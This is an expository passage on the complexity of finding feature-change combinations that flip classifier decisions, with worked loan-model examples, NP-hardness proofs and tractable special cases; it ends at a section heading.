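# Searching for adversarial combinations of feature changes: NP-hardness, approximation and parallel testing

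## What it means to change several features at once

An adversarial combination of feature changes is a set of edits to one input of a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) that together reverse the classifier's decision, even though each edit alone may not. For example, a credit model can reject an applicant whichever single entry on her form changes, but approve her when two particular entries change together. Testing the entries one at a time will never reveal this, and the number of possible groups of entries soon becomes too large for any computer to test them all.

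Much of the early research on such attacks dealt with image classifiers, where changes to pixels too slight for a person to notice can change the label. Models have the same weakness on tabular data, such as a table with one row per loan application and one column per item on the form. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on tabular models, in fields including credit scoring, fraud detection and network security. It illustrates the weakness with a fraud detector that lets a fraudulent payment through when the amount changes from 100 euros to 101.

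### Instances, distances and two questions

A feature is one input variable of a model, such as income, device type or a pixel. An instance is one input with a value for every feature. A combination is a set of features that change together, along with the new value of each. For example, raising the stated income to 40,000 and switching the loan term to five years is one combination, and raising the income to 50,000 instead would make it a different one. A decision flip occurs when changing the input changes the model's output class.

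The L0 distance between two instances is the number of features in which they differ, regardless of how much each value changes. An applicant who adds one euro to her income and an applicant who doubles it are both at distance 1 from the original form. Other common distances measure the size of the changes. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all features, and the L∞ distance is the largest single difference. Using either on a loan form requires deciding how many euros of income equal one year of employment, which counting changed fields avoids. The count also approximates an attacker's effort if each false entry requires its own forged document. If some entries are harder to fake than others, each feature can have its own weight. The search method in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) includes this option.

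The change budget, written k, is the largest number of features that a test or an attacker may change at once. Two questions follow from it:

1. Does any combination of at most k changes flip the decision for this instance?
2. What is the smallest combination that flips it?

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study the first question for models with yes/no features, under the name MinimumChangeRequired. Kantchelian and colleagues study the second, which they call the optimal evasion problem. The task is to find the instance nearest to x that the model puts in a different class. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates bounded attacks, which must stay within a fixed budget, from unbounded attacks, which search for the smallest change that works. The budget limits the size of the change,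 which is not necessarily the number of features changed.

An answer to either question helps with the other. Anyone who knows the size of the smallest combination only has to compare it with k. Conversely, a method that answers the yes/no question can find the smallest size by repetition. Because the budget is "at most k", a yes for two changes is also a yes for three, so the searcher can halve the range of possible sizes each time, and five questions are enough for 30 features. Barceló and colleagues point out that if the yes/no question is hard, finding the minimum is hard too.

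The same search can explain a decision. Barceló and colleagues imagine that an automated system rejects a paper, and the author learns that it would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. These changes are a smallest flipping combination, offered as advice. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) uses one few-feature search both to explain decisions and to assess robustness. It applies the search to seven tabular datasets and to images, and counts the changed features as one measure of quality.

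A flipped prediction can be correct. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from employed to unemployed. The L0 distance is 1, and a model that now rejects the loan is probably right, because the applicant has become a worse risk. Someone who knows the domain therefore has to judge which of the flips the search finds are errors.

### A loan model with four features

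Many models on tabular data are tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees by adding or voting. A decision tree is a series of tests on single features, such as whether income is below 30,000. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, an end point that holds a number. In the form that Kantchelian and colleagues analyse, an instance follows one path through every tree, and the model adds the numbers at the leaves it reaches. The predicted class depends on whether the sum is above 0.

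Take a loan model with four yes/no features, a, b, c and d, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. It approves an application when the score is above 0, and it has three trees:

- Tree 1 gives -2 unless a and b are both 1, in which case it gives +3.
- Tree 2 adds 1 if c is 1, and otherwise nothing.
- Tree 3 adds 0.5 if d is 1, and otherwise nothing.

The applicant has 0 for all four features. Her score is -2 and the model rejects her. With four single changes and six pairs, it is easy to write out every combination within a budget of 2:

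| Features set to 1 | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | -2 | 0 | 0 | -2 | reject |
| a | -2 | 0 | 0 | -2 | reject |
| b | -2 | 0 | 0 | -2 | reject |
| c | -2 | 1 | 0 | -1 | reject |
| d | -2 | 0 | 0.5 | -1.5 | reject |
| a, b | +3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | approve |
| a, c | -2 | 1 | 0 | -1 | reject |
| a, d | -2 | 0 | 0.5 | -1.5 | reject |
| b, c | -2 | 1 | 0 | -1 | reject |
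| b, d | -2 | 0 | 0.5 | -1.5 | reject |
| c, d | -2 | 1 | 0.5 | -0.5 | reject |

No single change flips the decision, so the answer to the first question is no for k = 1. It is yes for k = 2, and the smallest combination that flips the decision is a together with b.

Setting either a or b to 1 on its own leaves the score unchanged, but setting both to 1 raises it by 5. Features c and d add 1 and 0.5 separately and 1.5 together, so their combined effect can be predicted by measuring each alone. If every feature in a model worked like c and d, one-at-a-time tests would be enough to work out the effect of changing any group. They are not enough when features interact, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

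Neural networks can produce the same behaviour. A small network of the kind Barceló and colleagues study passes the features through a layer of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds a constant, and replaces the result with 0 if it is negative, an operation known as ReLU. The output is a weighted sum of the units plus another constant, and its sign decides the class. Three units are enough to rebuild the loan model. The first computes a + b - 1, which produces the interaction between a and b because the unit gives 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. The second and third pass c and d through unchanged. With weights of 5, 1 and 0.5 on the three units and a constant of -2, the network's score matches that of the trees on all 16 possible applicants.

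### How many combinations there are

For a model with n features, each with m alternative values besides the current one, the number of combinations that change exactly k features is

C(n, k) × m^k

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The loan example has n = 4 and m = 1, which gives four single changes and six pairs.

A more realistic model might have 30 features. The Lending Club loan data in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a robustness study of credit models, has 28. Suppose each of the 30 features has 9 alternative values. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration only, that a computer evaluates the model 10,000 times a second.

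| k | Sets of features, C(30, k) | Choices of values, 9^k | Combinations | Time for one applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 9 | 270 | 0.03 seconds |
| 2 | 435 | 81 | 35,235 | 3.5 seconds |
| 3 | 4,060 | 729 | 2,959,740 | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 27,405 | 6,561 | 179,804,205 | 5 hours |
| 5 | 142,506 | 59,049 | 8,414,836,794 | 9.7 days |

A sixth change raises the count to about 316 billion and the time to a year. With no limit on k, there are 10^30 possible instances, since each of the 30 features can take any of 10 values.

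For a tree ensemble, nine alternative values can be enough to cover a numeric feature such as income, because the trees only compare it with fixed thresholds. If the trees use nine different thresholds for income, these divide the income scale into ten intervals, and every income within an interval leads to the same score. Testing one value from each of the nine intervals that do not contain the original income therefore covers every possible income. An ensemble with more thresholds needs more test values. A neural network generally has no such intervals, so nine values of a numeric feature are only a sample.

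The table counts every combination, including those that describe no possible applicant, so rules on valid inputs reduce the number. It also shows that searching all combinations is feasible for small budgets. For a fixed k, the count grows roughly as the k-th power of the number of features, so doubling the features gives about four times as many pairs. The search becomes difficult when k also grows.

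### Deliberate changes and accidental errors

Several features of an instance can change because someone alters them to get a different decision, or because something has gone wrong with the data. The model's score doesn't depend on the reason for the change, but the two cases call for different measurements.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), a study of large pre-trained models for tables, considers an attacker who can see the model's weights and wants to turn any loan application into an approval. Because the attacker chooses which combination to enter, having many harmless combinations does not protect the model. If one pair in 35,235 flips the decision and the attacker can find it and enter it, the model fails. The pair still exists when the attacker knows less about the model, though finding it may take longer.

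The risk from accidental errors depends on how often the harmful combination occurs. Suppose each field on the loan form has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The model then approves the applicant by accident only if a and b are both wrong, which happens once in 10,000 such applications, whereas an attacker who controls those two fields succeeds every time.

The errors may not be independent, though. A faulty import that shifts two columns, or one outdated record that feeds two fields, corrupts both at once. If every error in a came with an error in b, the accidental approvals would rise to one in 100. How often real errors coincide depends on a company's data systems, so it can't be determined by searching the model alone. Research on attacks gives little help either. Dyrmishi and colleagues define an attack as a deliberate perturbation, and their review excludes methods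 that perturb inputs at random without an adversarial formulation.

### P, NP and what "hard" means

The table shows that checking every combination soon becomes impractical, but the search may still be easy if a cleverer method can avoid most of the checking. Complexity theory therefore measures a problem's difficulty by how the running time of the best possible method grows with the size of the input.

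A method runs in polynomial time if its worst-case running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes/no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every yes has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The first question is in NP for tree ensembles and for networks of the kind described above, because the combination itself proves a yes. For example, anyone given "set a and b to 1" can count two changes, run the model once and get a score of 3. A no has no obvious short proof. In the 30-feature model, the straightforward way to show that no combination of up to five changes works is to run the model on all 8.6 billion of them.

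Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates the gap with a route-planning problem. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, and anyone with the data could verify its length. Proof that his route was the shortest came only in May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on a single machine.

To compare the difficulty of two problems, theorists use a reduction, a fast procedure that translates every case of problem A into a case of problem B with the same answer. A fast method for B would then also solve A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce one known NP-hard problem to it. Barceló and colleagues proved that the first question is NP-complete for ReLU networks,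 and Kantchelian and colleagues found an NP-complete problem within the search on tree ensembles. The next section explains how such a proof works. The second question, which asks for a combination instead of a yes or no, is NP-hard in both cases.

No one knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and no one has proved that such a method cannot exist. If one existed, P and NP would be the same class. Most theorists expect that the two classes differ, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in this at 96%.

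Showing that a problem is NP-hard also does not show that it takes exponential time. This distinction became important in October 2026, when OpenAI announced a method for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying a list of logical conditions, whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. This would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that no such method exists. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported at the time that no independent expert had validated the proof, but a month later Aaronson wrote of the refutation as an established result. Even if the proof is correct, the method does not run in polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open and existing NP-hardness results still hold.

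NP-hardness describes the worst case across a whole class of models. Unless P equals NP, no fast method works on every tree ensemble, but this does not determine how long the search will take on a particular one. Kantchelian and colleagues noted right after their proof that common training methods might produce ensembles that are easy to search in practice.

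## Why finding a decision-changing combination is NP-hard

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that the search is NP-hard for tree ensembles by translating 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT problem has variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions on them, known as clauses. Each clause joins three variables with "or", and any of the three can have a "not" in front of it. The question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once. For example, these two clauses share the variables p, q and r:

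1. p or q or r
2. (not p) or (not q) or r

Making p true and q and r false satisfies both clauses. If q is also true, the first clause still holds but the second is false. A single clause is easy to satisfy, since only one of the eight settings of its variables makes it false. Satisfying them all becomes hard when thousands of clauses share the same variables, because a change that satisfies one clause can make another false.

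### Turning clauses into trees

The translation produces a tree ensemble with one feature for each variable and one tree for each clause. A feature value above 0.5 stands for true. Each tree tests the three variables of its clause in turn, and as soon as one of them makes the clause true, the instance goes to a leaf with value +1. If none does, the instance reaches the remaining leaf, whose value is minus the number of clauses in the whole formula.

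With two clauses, the leaf for a false clause is worth -2. The tree for the second clause starts by testing p, and gives +1 if p is 0. Otherwise it tests q, and gives +1 if q is 0. If q is 1 as well, it tests r, and gives +1 if r is 1 and -2 if r is 0. As in the loan example, the model approves when the sum is above 0:

| p, q, r | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | -2 | +1 | -1 | reject |
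| 1, 0, 0 | +1 | +1 | 2 | approve |
| 1, 1, 0 | +1 | -2 | -1 | reject |
| 1, 1, 1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | approve |

The four assignments missing from the table satisfy both clauses and also score 2.

With m clauses, a satisfying assignment scores m. If exactly one clause is false, the score is -m + (m - 1) = -1, and each further false clause lowers it. If the leaf for a false clause were worth only -1, the true clauses could outweigh it, and the model would approve assignments that don't satisfy the formula. With the leaf at -m, the model approves exactly the satisfying assignments, so it approves some input if and only if the formula has a solution.

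The individual trees reveal little about the answer. Suppose a formula contains all eight clauses that p, q and r can form, one for each way of placing the "nots". Every assignment breaks exactly one clause and scores -8 + 7 = -1, so the model rejects every input, even though each tree alone gives +1 on seven of the eight possible inputs. We can check this by listing the inputs when there are three variables, but hundreds of variables produce too many inputs to list.

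The translation is also fast, taking time proportional to the length of the formula. A formula with 1,000 clauses becomes 1,000 trees with three tests each. A fast method for finding an approved input would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. The problem is also in NP, because running the trees on an approved input quickly confirms that one exists, so it is NP-complete.

In the simplest form of random forest, each tree casts one vote of equal weight, so no leaf can be worth -m. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) gets around this by combining m clause trees, one for each clause, with m - 1 trees that always vote to reject. A majority of the 2m - 1 trees is m votes, so the forest approves only if every clause tree votes to approve. The two-clause example needs three trees, one of which always votes to reject. Giving every tree the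 same weight turns the forest into a boosted ensemble with the same decisions, which extends the proof to boosted trees.

### Why the choice of distance makes no difference

Kantchelian and colleagues conclude from this proof that the optimal evasion problem is hard for every distance, because merely finding an input in the other class is already hard. A method that solves the problem must return such an input whenever one exists, so its answer shows whether the formula has a solution, regardless of whether it minimises the L0, L1 or L∞ distance.

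An evasion search also needs a starting instance, which the 2016 proof does not supply. Audemard and colleagues provide one by adding an extra variable to the formula and an extra clause that requires at least one variable to be false. The search starts from the instance in which every feature is 1. That instance violates the extra clause, so the model always rejects it. If the original formula has a solution, setting the extra variable to 0 satisfies the extra clause too, so the model accepts the resulting input and a decision flip exists. If the original formula has no solution, the model rejects every input, so no flip exists.

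The same construction shows that the problem is still NP-hard when at most k features may change and k can be any size. When k equals the number of features, the limit allows every possible instance, so a fast method that worked for every k would also solve the logical problem. This result does not carry over to a small k that stays fixed as the model grows, which the next section covers.

### Encoding a formula in a neural network

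Neural networks have no leaves, but a few ReLU units can reproduce the logic of a clause. For features that are 0 or 1, "not p" is 1 - p, and "p or q or r" is

1 - ReLU(1 - p - q - r)

If all three features are 0, the ReLU gives 1 and the result is 0. If any of them is 1, the ReLU gives 0 and the result is 1. Replacing p and q with 1 - p and 1 - q turns the second clause of the example into 1 - ReLU(p + q - r - 1). The network then adds the clause values, and a total of 2 means both clauses hold.

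Katz and colleagues used this kind of encoding in 2017 to argue that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Given linear conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, the verification problem is to decide whether any permitted input leads to a permitted output. For example, one might check whether a loan model approves anyone whose income and age lie within given ranges. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange agreed with the claim but found gaps in both halves of the proof.

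One gap concerned inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose every feature is 0.5. Each variable in a clause then contributes 0.5 whether or not it has a "not", so each clause adds up to 1.5 and the network treats it as true. Every 3-SAT formula would appear to have a solution, including the one with all eight clauses. The network therefore needs extra units that detect values other than 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues had included such units, but Sälzer and Lange showed that they let every value between 0 and 1 through. Their replacement is

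ReLU(0.5 - x) + ReLU(x - 0.5) - 0.5

which equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1. Requiring this output to be 0 for every feature rules out the false solutions. Katz and colleagues had also repaired this half of the proof, in a different way, in a longer version of their paper.

The other gap was in the argument that the problem lies in NP. The original argument used a working input as proof of a yes answer, but it did not rule out inputs whose values are real numbers too long to write down in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLU units are active and which give 0. Once these states are fixed, the network is a linear function, and known methods can find a suitable input or show that none exists in polynomial time. It also follows that if any input works, then one short enough to write down in polynomial time works too.

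Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Their construction needs two units per variable and one per clause, or eight units for the example above. Another version has more layers, but its weights and constants take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

### When a flip is easy to find but a small one is not

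A limit on the number of changed features can't be written as a set of linear conditions on the inputs, so the budget question for neural networks needs a separate proof. Barceló and colleagues give one that starts from a different NP-complete problem, vertex cover. The problem is to decide, for a set of points joined by lines, whether some set of at most k points touches every line. This is equivalent to deciding whether k guards posted at junctions can watch every corridor in a building.

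Take four junctions, A, B, C and D, with corridors that form a square. Each corridor becomes a clause, because a guard must stand at one of its ends:

(A or B) and (B or C) and (C or D) and (D or A)

Barceló and colleagues build a ReLU network that outputs 1 when such a formula is true and 0 otherwise. The starting instance has 0 for every feature, meaning no guards, so the network outputs 0. Flipping the decision with at most k changes is therefore equivalent to covering every corridor with at most k guards. In the square, no single change flips the decision. Of the six pairs, only A with C and B with D flip it, because two neighbouring guards always leave one corridor unwatched.

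Finding any flip is hard in the 3-SAT construction, but it takes no search in the 2020 construction, because a guard at every junction covers every corridor. Finding a flip within the budget is NP-complete there, so the 2020 hardness result applies only to attackers who can change a limited number of features. The same corridor formula can be turned into trees, with two tests per tree instead of three, so a tree ensemble can also be trivial to flip when any number of changes is allowed but hard to flip with only a few.

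The result holds even for networks with only a few layers. Audemard and colleagues prove that finding the nearest instance that changes the decision is also NP-hard for networks whose units output only 0 or 1, and for binarised networks, whose connection weights are all 1 or -1. Storing a model with less precision therefore does not make the search easy in general.

### Attacking a model and training a robust one

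The proofs above concern finding an attack on an existing model. A developer who wants to prevent attacks has to find weights for which no attack works. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) compared the difficulty of these two tasks for ReLU classifiers.

For the attacker, they prove that deciding whether a decision-changing input exists within a given distance is NP-complete. Their proof again encodes a 3-SAT formula. Every feature of the starting input is 0.5, values above 0.5 count as true, and the network's decision changes when the resulting assignment satisfies the formula. The proof covers the L1 and L∞ distances and a family of similar measures. The family does not include the L0 distance, but Barceló and colleagues' result covers L0 for yes/no features.

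Marro and Lombardi prove that the defender's problem, finding robust weights, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even if the model has to be robust around only one input. Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. An attacker has to determine whether there *exists* a change that flips the decision, while a defender has to determine whether there *exist* weights for which *every* allowed change leaves the decision as it was.

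To see the effect of the second condition, suppose a model has one adjustable setting, 0 or 1, and an attacker chooses the value of one yes/no feature. If the decision flips whenever the feature equals the setting, neither setting is safe, because the attacker can match either. If it flips only when the feature and the setting are both 1, the defender can choose 0 and no attack works. To tell the two cases apart, the defender has to consider every reply to every setting. With 50 settings and 50 features, there are 2^50 ways to choose the settings and 2^50 replies to each.

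If a machine could solve any NP problem instantly, the attacker could use it to find a flip immediately. The defender could use it to check any particular set of weights, but would still have to find the right set among an enormous number of them. Most theorists believe that no polynomial-time method could find it even with such a machine, although no one has proved this, just as no one has proved that P ≠ NP.

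Marro and Lombardi suggest that this gap helps to explain why researchers keep breaking new defences. They list several examples, including defensive distillation, a training method that Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2016. They also point out that logic problems with the extra "every" are much harder to solve in practice than those without it. The record of broken defences fits their explanation, but other advantages that the paper names could also help explain it. Attackers can work on one input at a time and query the finished model before choosing a change, and they don't have to preserve its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

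The theorem also does not show that attacks are easy or that robust models are impossible. Attacking is NP-hard in the worst case, and a model that rejects every loan application is easy to build and perfectly robust, since no change can flip its decision, but it is useless. Robust training becomes hard only when the choice of weights is restricted. The proof requires certain weights to be 0 or 1. In practice, the main restriction is that the model must be accurate, and how hard this makes training depends on the data and the type of model.

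The result also does not apply to every kind of defence. Marro and Lombardi describe one, called Counter-Attack, that works when the model is in use instead of during training. It runs an attack on the model for each incoming input. If the attack finds a change within a set distance that flips the decision, the system refuses to decide and passes the case to a person or a slower model. Suppose an attacker alters a rejected application, staying within that distance, to get it approved. The original application is just as close to the altered one and has a different decision, so the check finds it and flags the altered version.

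When it uses an exact attack, this check blocks every attack within the chosen distance. Running the check is NP-hard, while getting past it with a larger change is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so the asymmetry now favours the defender. However, the system has to solve an NP-hard problem for every decision, and it also flags honest applicants who are close to the boundary. Marro and Lombardi add that an attacker who can make much larger changes than the check covers can probably fool it easily.

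### A large search space is not enough

The exponential number of combinations doesn't by itself prove that finding a harmful one is NP-hard, though this is a common argument. A list of 30 different names can be arranged in about 2.7 × 10^32 orders, only one of which is alphabetical, yet a computer can sort the list almost instantly because it doesn't have to try the orders one by one.

A model with 30 yes/no features has about a billion possible inputs, whether it is a single decision tree, a linear model or a neural network. But Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of changes that flips the decision takes linear time for the first two, for reasons the next section explains. The search is hard for ensembles and neural networks because they can represent any set of clauses, so finding an approved input can require satisfying all the clauses at once.

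A hardness proof has to translate logical formulas into questions about classifiers, as all the proofs in this section do. A question about a classifier can often be translated into a formula and given to a program that solves such formulas, but this shows only that the classifier problem is no harder than the logical one. It might be much easier. Audemard and colleagues make this point about decision trees, for which a logic solver would be more powerful than necessary.

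### A hard problem can have easy cases

NP-hardness does not protect a particular model from attack, because the theorems describe only the worst case and do not show that a bank's fraud detector is one of the hard cases. Marro and Lombardi say that they choose the networks in their proofs without considering how likely such networks are to arise naturally. There is no particular reason to expect that fitting trees to loan records will produce a model that encodes a difficult logic puzzle.

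The difficulty of the search also depends on the model's size. At the 10,000 evaluations a second assumed earlier, testing every input would take about 30 hours for a model with 30 yes/no features and more than three million years for one with 60. NP-hardness concerns how the work grows as models get larger, so it doesn't guarantee that the search will be hard for a model of any particular size.

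An attacker also rarely needs the smallest possible change. Marro and Lombardi measured how close approximate attacks come to it on small image classifiers with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They ran a group of seven attacks on about 2,200 images from each of two standard datasets, and used an exact solver to find the true minimum. On average, the attacks found changes that were only 2% to 5% larger than the minimum. A faster version of the attacks did about as well and took roughly eight hours on one desktop computer. The main experiment, which included the exact solver, used about 45,000 processor-core hours on a cluster.

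The comparison used the L∞ distance, which measures the largest change to any pixel rather than the number of pixels changed. It also left out the 12% to 16% of cases in which the solver failed to establish the minimum, and the approximate attacks may have done worse on those. Even so, the results show that on ordinary trained networks, finding a nearly minimal change can take little computation, while proving that it is minimal still takes a lot.

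The 3-SAT proof was written for tree ensembles. Kantchelian and colleagues compared tree ensembles with several other types of model, including a neural network and linear classifiers, on recognising handwritten digits. The ensembles were consistently the easiest to fool, even though their accuracy was competitive.

Worst-case hardness is therefore a poor basis for security. Cryptography relies on problems that are hard in typical cases, and a classifier's defences can do the same. Marro and Lombardi cite Garg and colleagues (2020), who study a system in which every input must come with a valid cryptographic signature. An attacker with limited computing power then cannot fool the model in polynomial time, because doing so would require forging a signature. An ordinary credit or fraud model has no comparable source of hardness.

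## Models and limits that make the search easier

Some models are too simple to encode the logical formulas that make the search hard. For these models, a computer can quickly find the smallest combination of feature changes that changes the decision, even when there are billions of possible inputs.

### A single decision tree

To find the smallest flip in a single decision tree, we can go through the leaves that give the opposite decision and count how many features would have to change to reach each one. Features that the path to a leaf does not test can stay as they are.

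Suppose an applicant has an income of 25,000, debts of 20,000, one year in her current job and no guarantor. The tree first tests whether her income is at least 30,000. If it is lower, the tree approves only applicants with a guarantor and at least two years in the job. If it is higher, the tree approves anyone with debts below 10,000, and anyone with an income of at least 60,000 whatever their debts. The tree rejects her, and three of its leaves approve:

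| Path to the leaf | Features she must change | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Income below 30,000, a guarantor, two years in the job | guarantor, years in job | 2 |
| Income of at least 30,000, debts below 10,000 | income, debts | 2 |
| Income of at least 60,000, debts of at least 10,000 | income | 1 |

Raising her income to 60,000 is the smallest change that flips the output. The path to the third leaf tests income twice, against 30,000 and then 60,000, but one new value passes both tests and counts as one change.

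For decision trees with yes/no features, Barceló and colleagues find the fewest changes that flip a decision by working up from the leaves. A leaf with the opposite decision gets the number 0, and any other leaf gets infinity. Each test gets either the number on the branch the instance takes or the number on the other branch plus 1, whichever is smaller. The number at the top of the tree is the size of the smallest flip. The method visits every part of the tree once, so it takes linear time.

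It also works on decision diagrams, where separate branches can rejoin. A small diagram can contain an enormous number of paths, so checking them one by one could take far too long. The method requires that no path tests the same feature twice. The loan tree above breaks this requirement, so the method would count the change of income twice and miss the one-feature flip.

### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score and compares the score with a threshold. Logistic regression, a common model in credit scoring, makes its decisions this way. The features do not interact, so a given change moves the score by the same amount whatever other changes are made. We can call this amount the change's gain.

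Suppose an applicant has a score of -5.5, the model approves scores above 0, and three possible changes have gains of 5, 3 and 3. The largest gain brings the score to -0.5, and adding one of the others brings it to 2.5, so the smallest flip has two changes. In general, if the k changes with the largest gains don't flip the decision, no other set of k changes will, because none can raise the score by more. Barceló and colleagues prove that this search takes linear time. If a feature has several alternative values, only the one with the largest gain matters.

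Some tree ensembles are as easy to search as linear models. If every tree tests only one feature, the score is a sum of separate contributions from each feature. The best new value for income, for example, then doesn't depend on the other features, so the search can sort the features by gain.

### When some changes cost more than others

Sorting by gain can fail when some features are harder to change than others. Suppose the three changes from the last example have different costs:

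| Change | Gain | Cost | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The applicant still needs a total gain above 5.5. Picking changes by highest gain per unit of cost gives A first and then B or C, for a total cost of 7, but B and C together gain 6 and cost only 6.

This is an NP-hard version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. To see why it is NP-hard, suppose that every gain is a whole number and each change counts toward the limit by exactly its gain. An attacker who needs a total gain above 99.5 within a limit of 100 must then find changes whose gains add up to exactly 100. Deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total is NP-complete.

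When the costs are small whole numbers, however, dynamic programming solves the problem quickly. This technique builds up the answer from the answers to smaller problems. Here it records the largest gain available at each total cost, adding one change at a time:

| Changes considered | Cost up to 3 | Cost up to 4 | Cost up to 5 | Cost up to 6 | Cost up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
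| A, B | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| A, B, C | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The entry in the last row for a cost of 6 is the larger of two gains. Leaving out C keeps the gain of 5 from the row above. Including C uses 3 units of cost and adds 3 to the best gain available for the other 3 units, for a total of 6. The entry is therefore 6, the first in the last row above 5.5, so the lowest cost of a flip is 6.

With 30 possible changes and a total cost of at most 100, the table has about 3,000 entries, while there are about a billion possible sets of changes. But giving each cost one more digit makes the table ten times larger while adding only 30 digits to the input. The method is therefore fast when the costs are small, but it does not run in polynomial time when they can have many digits.

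Counting the inputs that a model approves can be harder than finding the smallest flip. Barceló and colleagues study this count when some features are fixed and the rest are free. If each free feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others, the count gives the probability of approval, which helps estimate the effect of random errors. Counting takes polynomial time for a single tree. For a linear model it is #P-complete, which theorists believe is harder than NP, although dynamic programming makes it fast when the weights are small whole numbers. The count can be closely approximated quickly for linear models with any weights, but not for ReLU networks under standard assumptions.

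### Ensembles whose trees share no features

The loan model from the first section is easy to search even though a and b interact. Only tree 1 uses a and b, only tree 2 uses c, and only tree 3 uses d. We can therefore find the best result for each tree separately, then decide how to divide the change budget among them.

With a budget of one change, the best option is to use it on tree 2, which is not enough for approval. With a budget of two, using both changes on tree 1 gains 5, while splitting them between trees 2 and 3 gains only 1.5. The same kind of table as in the knapsack example works for larger ensembles, with the number of changes counted against the budget.

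The trees in the 3-SAT construction, by contrast, share variables. A developer who wants a model that is quick to check could limit this sharing during training by dividing the features into small blocks and letting each tree use only one block. Several trees could use the same block, because a block of three yes/no features has only eight settings to try. But the model could not represent interactions between features in different blocks. If income and debt were in different blocks, for instance, the model could not give a large debt more weight for someone with a low income.

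### Small change budgets

An attacker may only be able to change two or three features. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that if the maximum number of changes, k, is fixed, testing every combination takes polynomial time for any model that is quick to evaluate. But the exponent grows with k. A model with 1,000 yes/no features has about 500,000 pairs of features and about 8 trillion sets of five.

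Parameterized complexity is the study of whether a search can avoid this growing exponent. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in time f(k) × n^c, where n is the size of the input and c is the same for every k. The factor f(k) can grow very quickly with k.

The last section's problem of watching every corridor with at most k guards is fixed-parameter tractable. We can pick an unwatched corridor, try a guard at each end in turn, and repeat. Each guard doubles the number of possibilities, so five guards give at most 32, whether the building has 100 junctions or 1,000. The hardness of the corridor problem therefore does not carry over to small budgets.

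The clique problem appears to be different. It asks whether a group of people includes k who all know each other, and no one has found a method for it whose exponent stays fixed as k grows. Most theorists believe that no such method exists. One argument for this is that the Exponential Time Hypothesis implies it. If the hypothesis is false, that argument fails, but this alone would not provide a method for clique. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-exponent method for it would also provide one for clique.

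Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding a flip within a budget of k is W[1]-hard for majority-vote tree ensembles, even when no tree tests more than two features. Their proof turns a clique problem into an ensemble. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all know each other, and Dan knows only Carla. Each person becomes a yes/no feature, and setting it to 1 puts that person in the group. The ensemble has nine trees:

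- Two trees cover the pairs who do not know each other, Ana with Dan and Ben with Dan. Each votes to approve unless both people are in the group.
- Four trees cover one person each, and vote to approve if that person is in the group.
- Three trees always vote to reject.

Approval takes five votes. The search starts with nobody in the group and has a budget of three:

| People in the group | Votes from pair trees | Votes from person trees | Total | Decision |
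|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 2 | 0 | 2 | reject |
| Ana, Ben | 2 | 2 | 4 | reject |
| Ana, Ben, Carla | 2 | 3 | 5 | approve |
| Ana, Carla, Dan | 1 | 3 | 4 | reject |
| Ana, Ben, Dan | 0 | 3 | 3 | reject |

Three changes can gain at most three votes from the person trees, so approval also requires both votes from the pair trees. So the only way to flip the decision is to choose three people who all know each other. The same construction works for larger groups, with more trees of the same kinds.

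The search is easy when every tree tests only one feature, but a second test per tree is enough to make it hard. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) show in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, the extended version of their study, that the search remains hard even if all the trees test features in the same order.

### Which limits on an ensemble help

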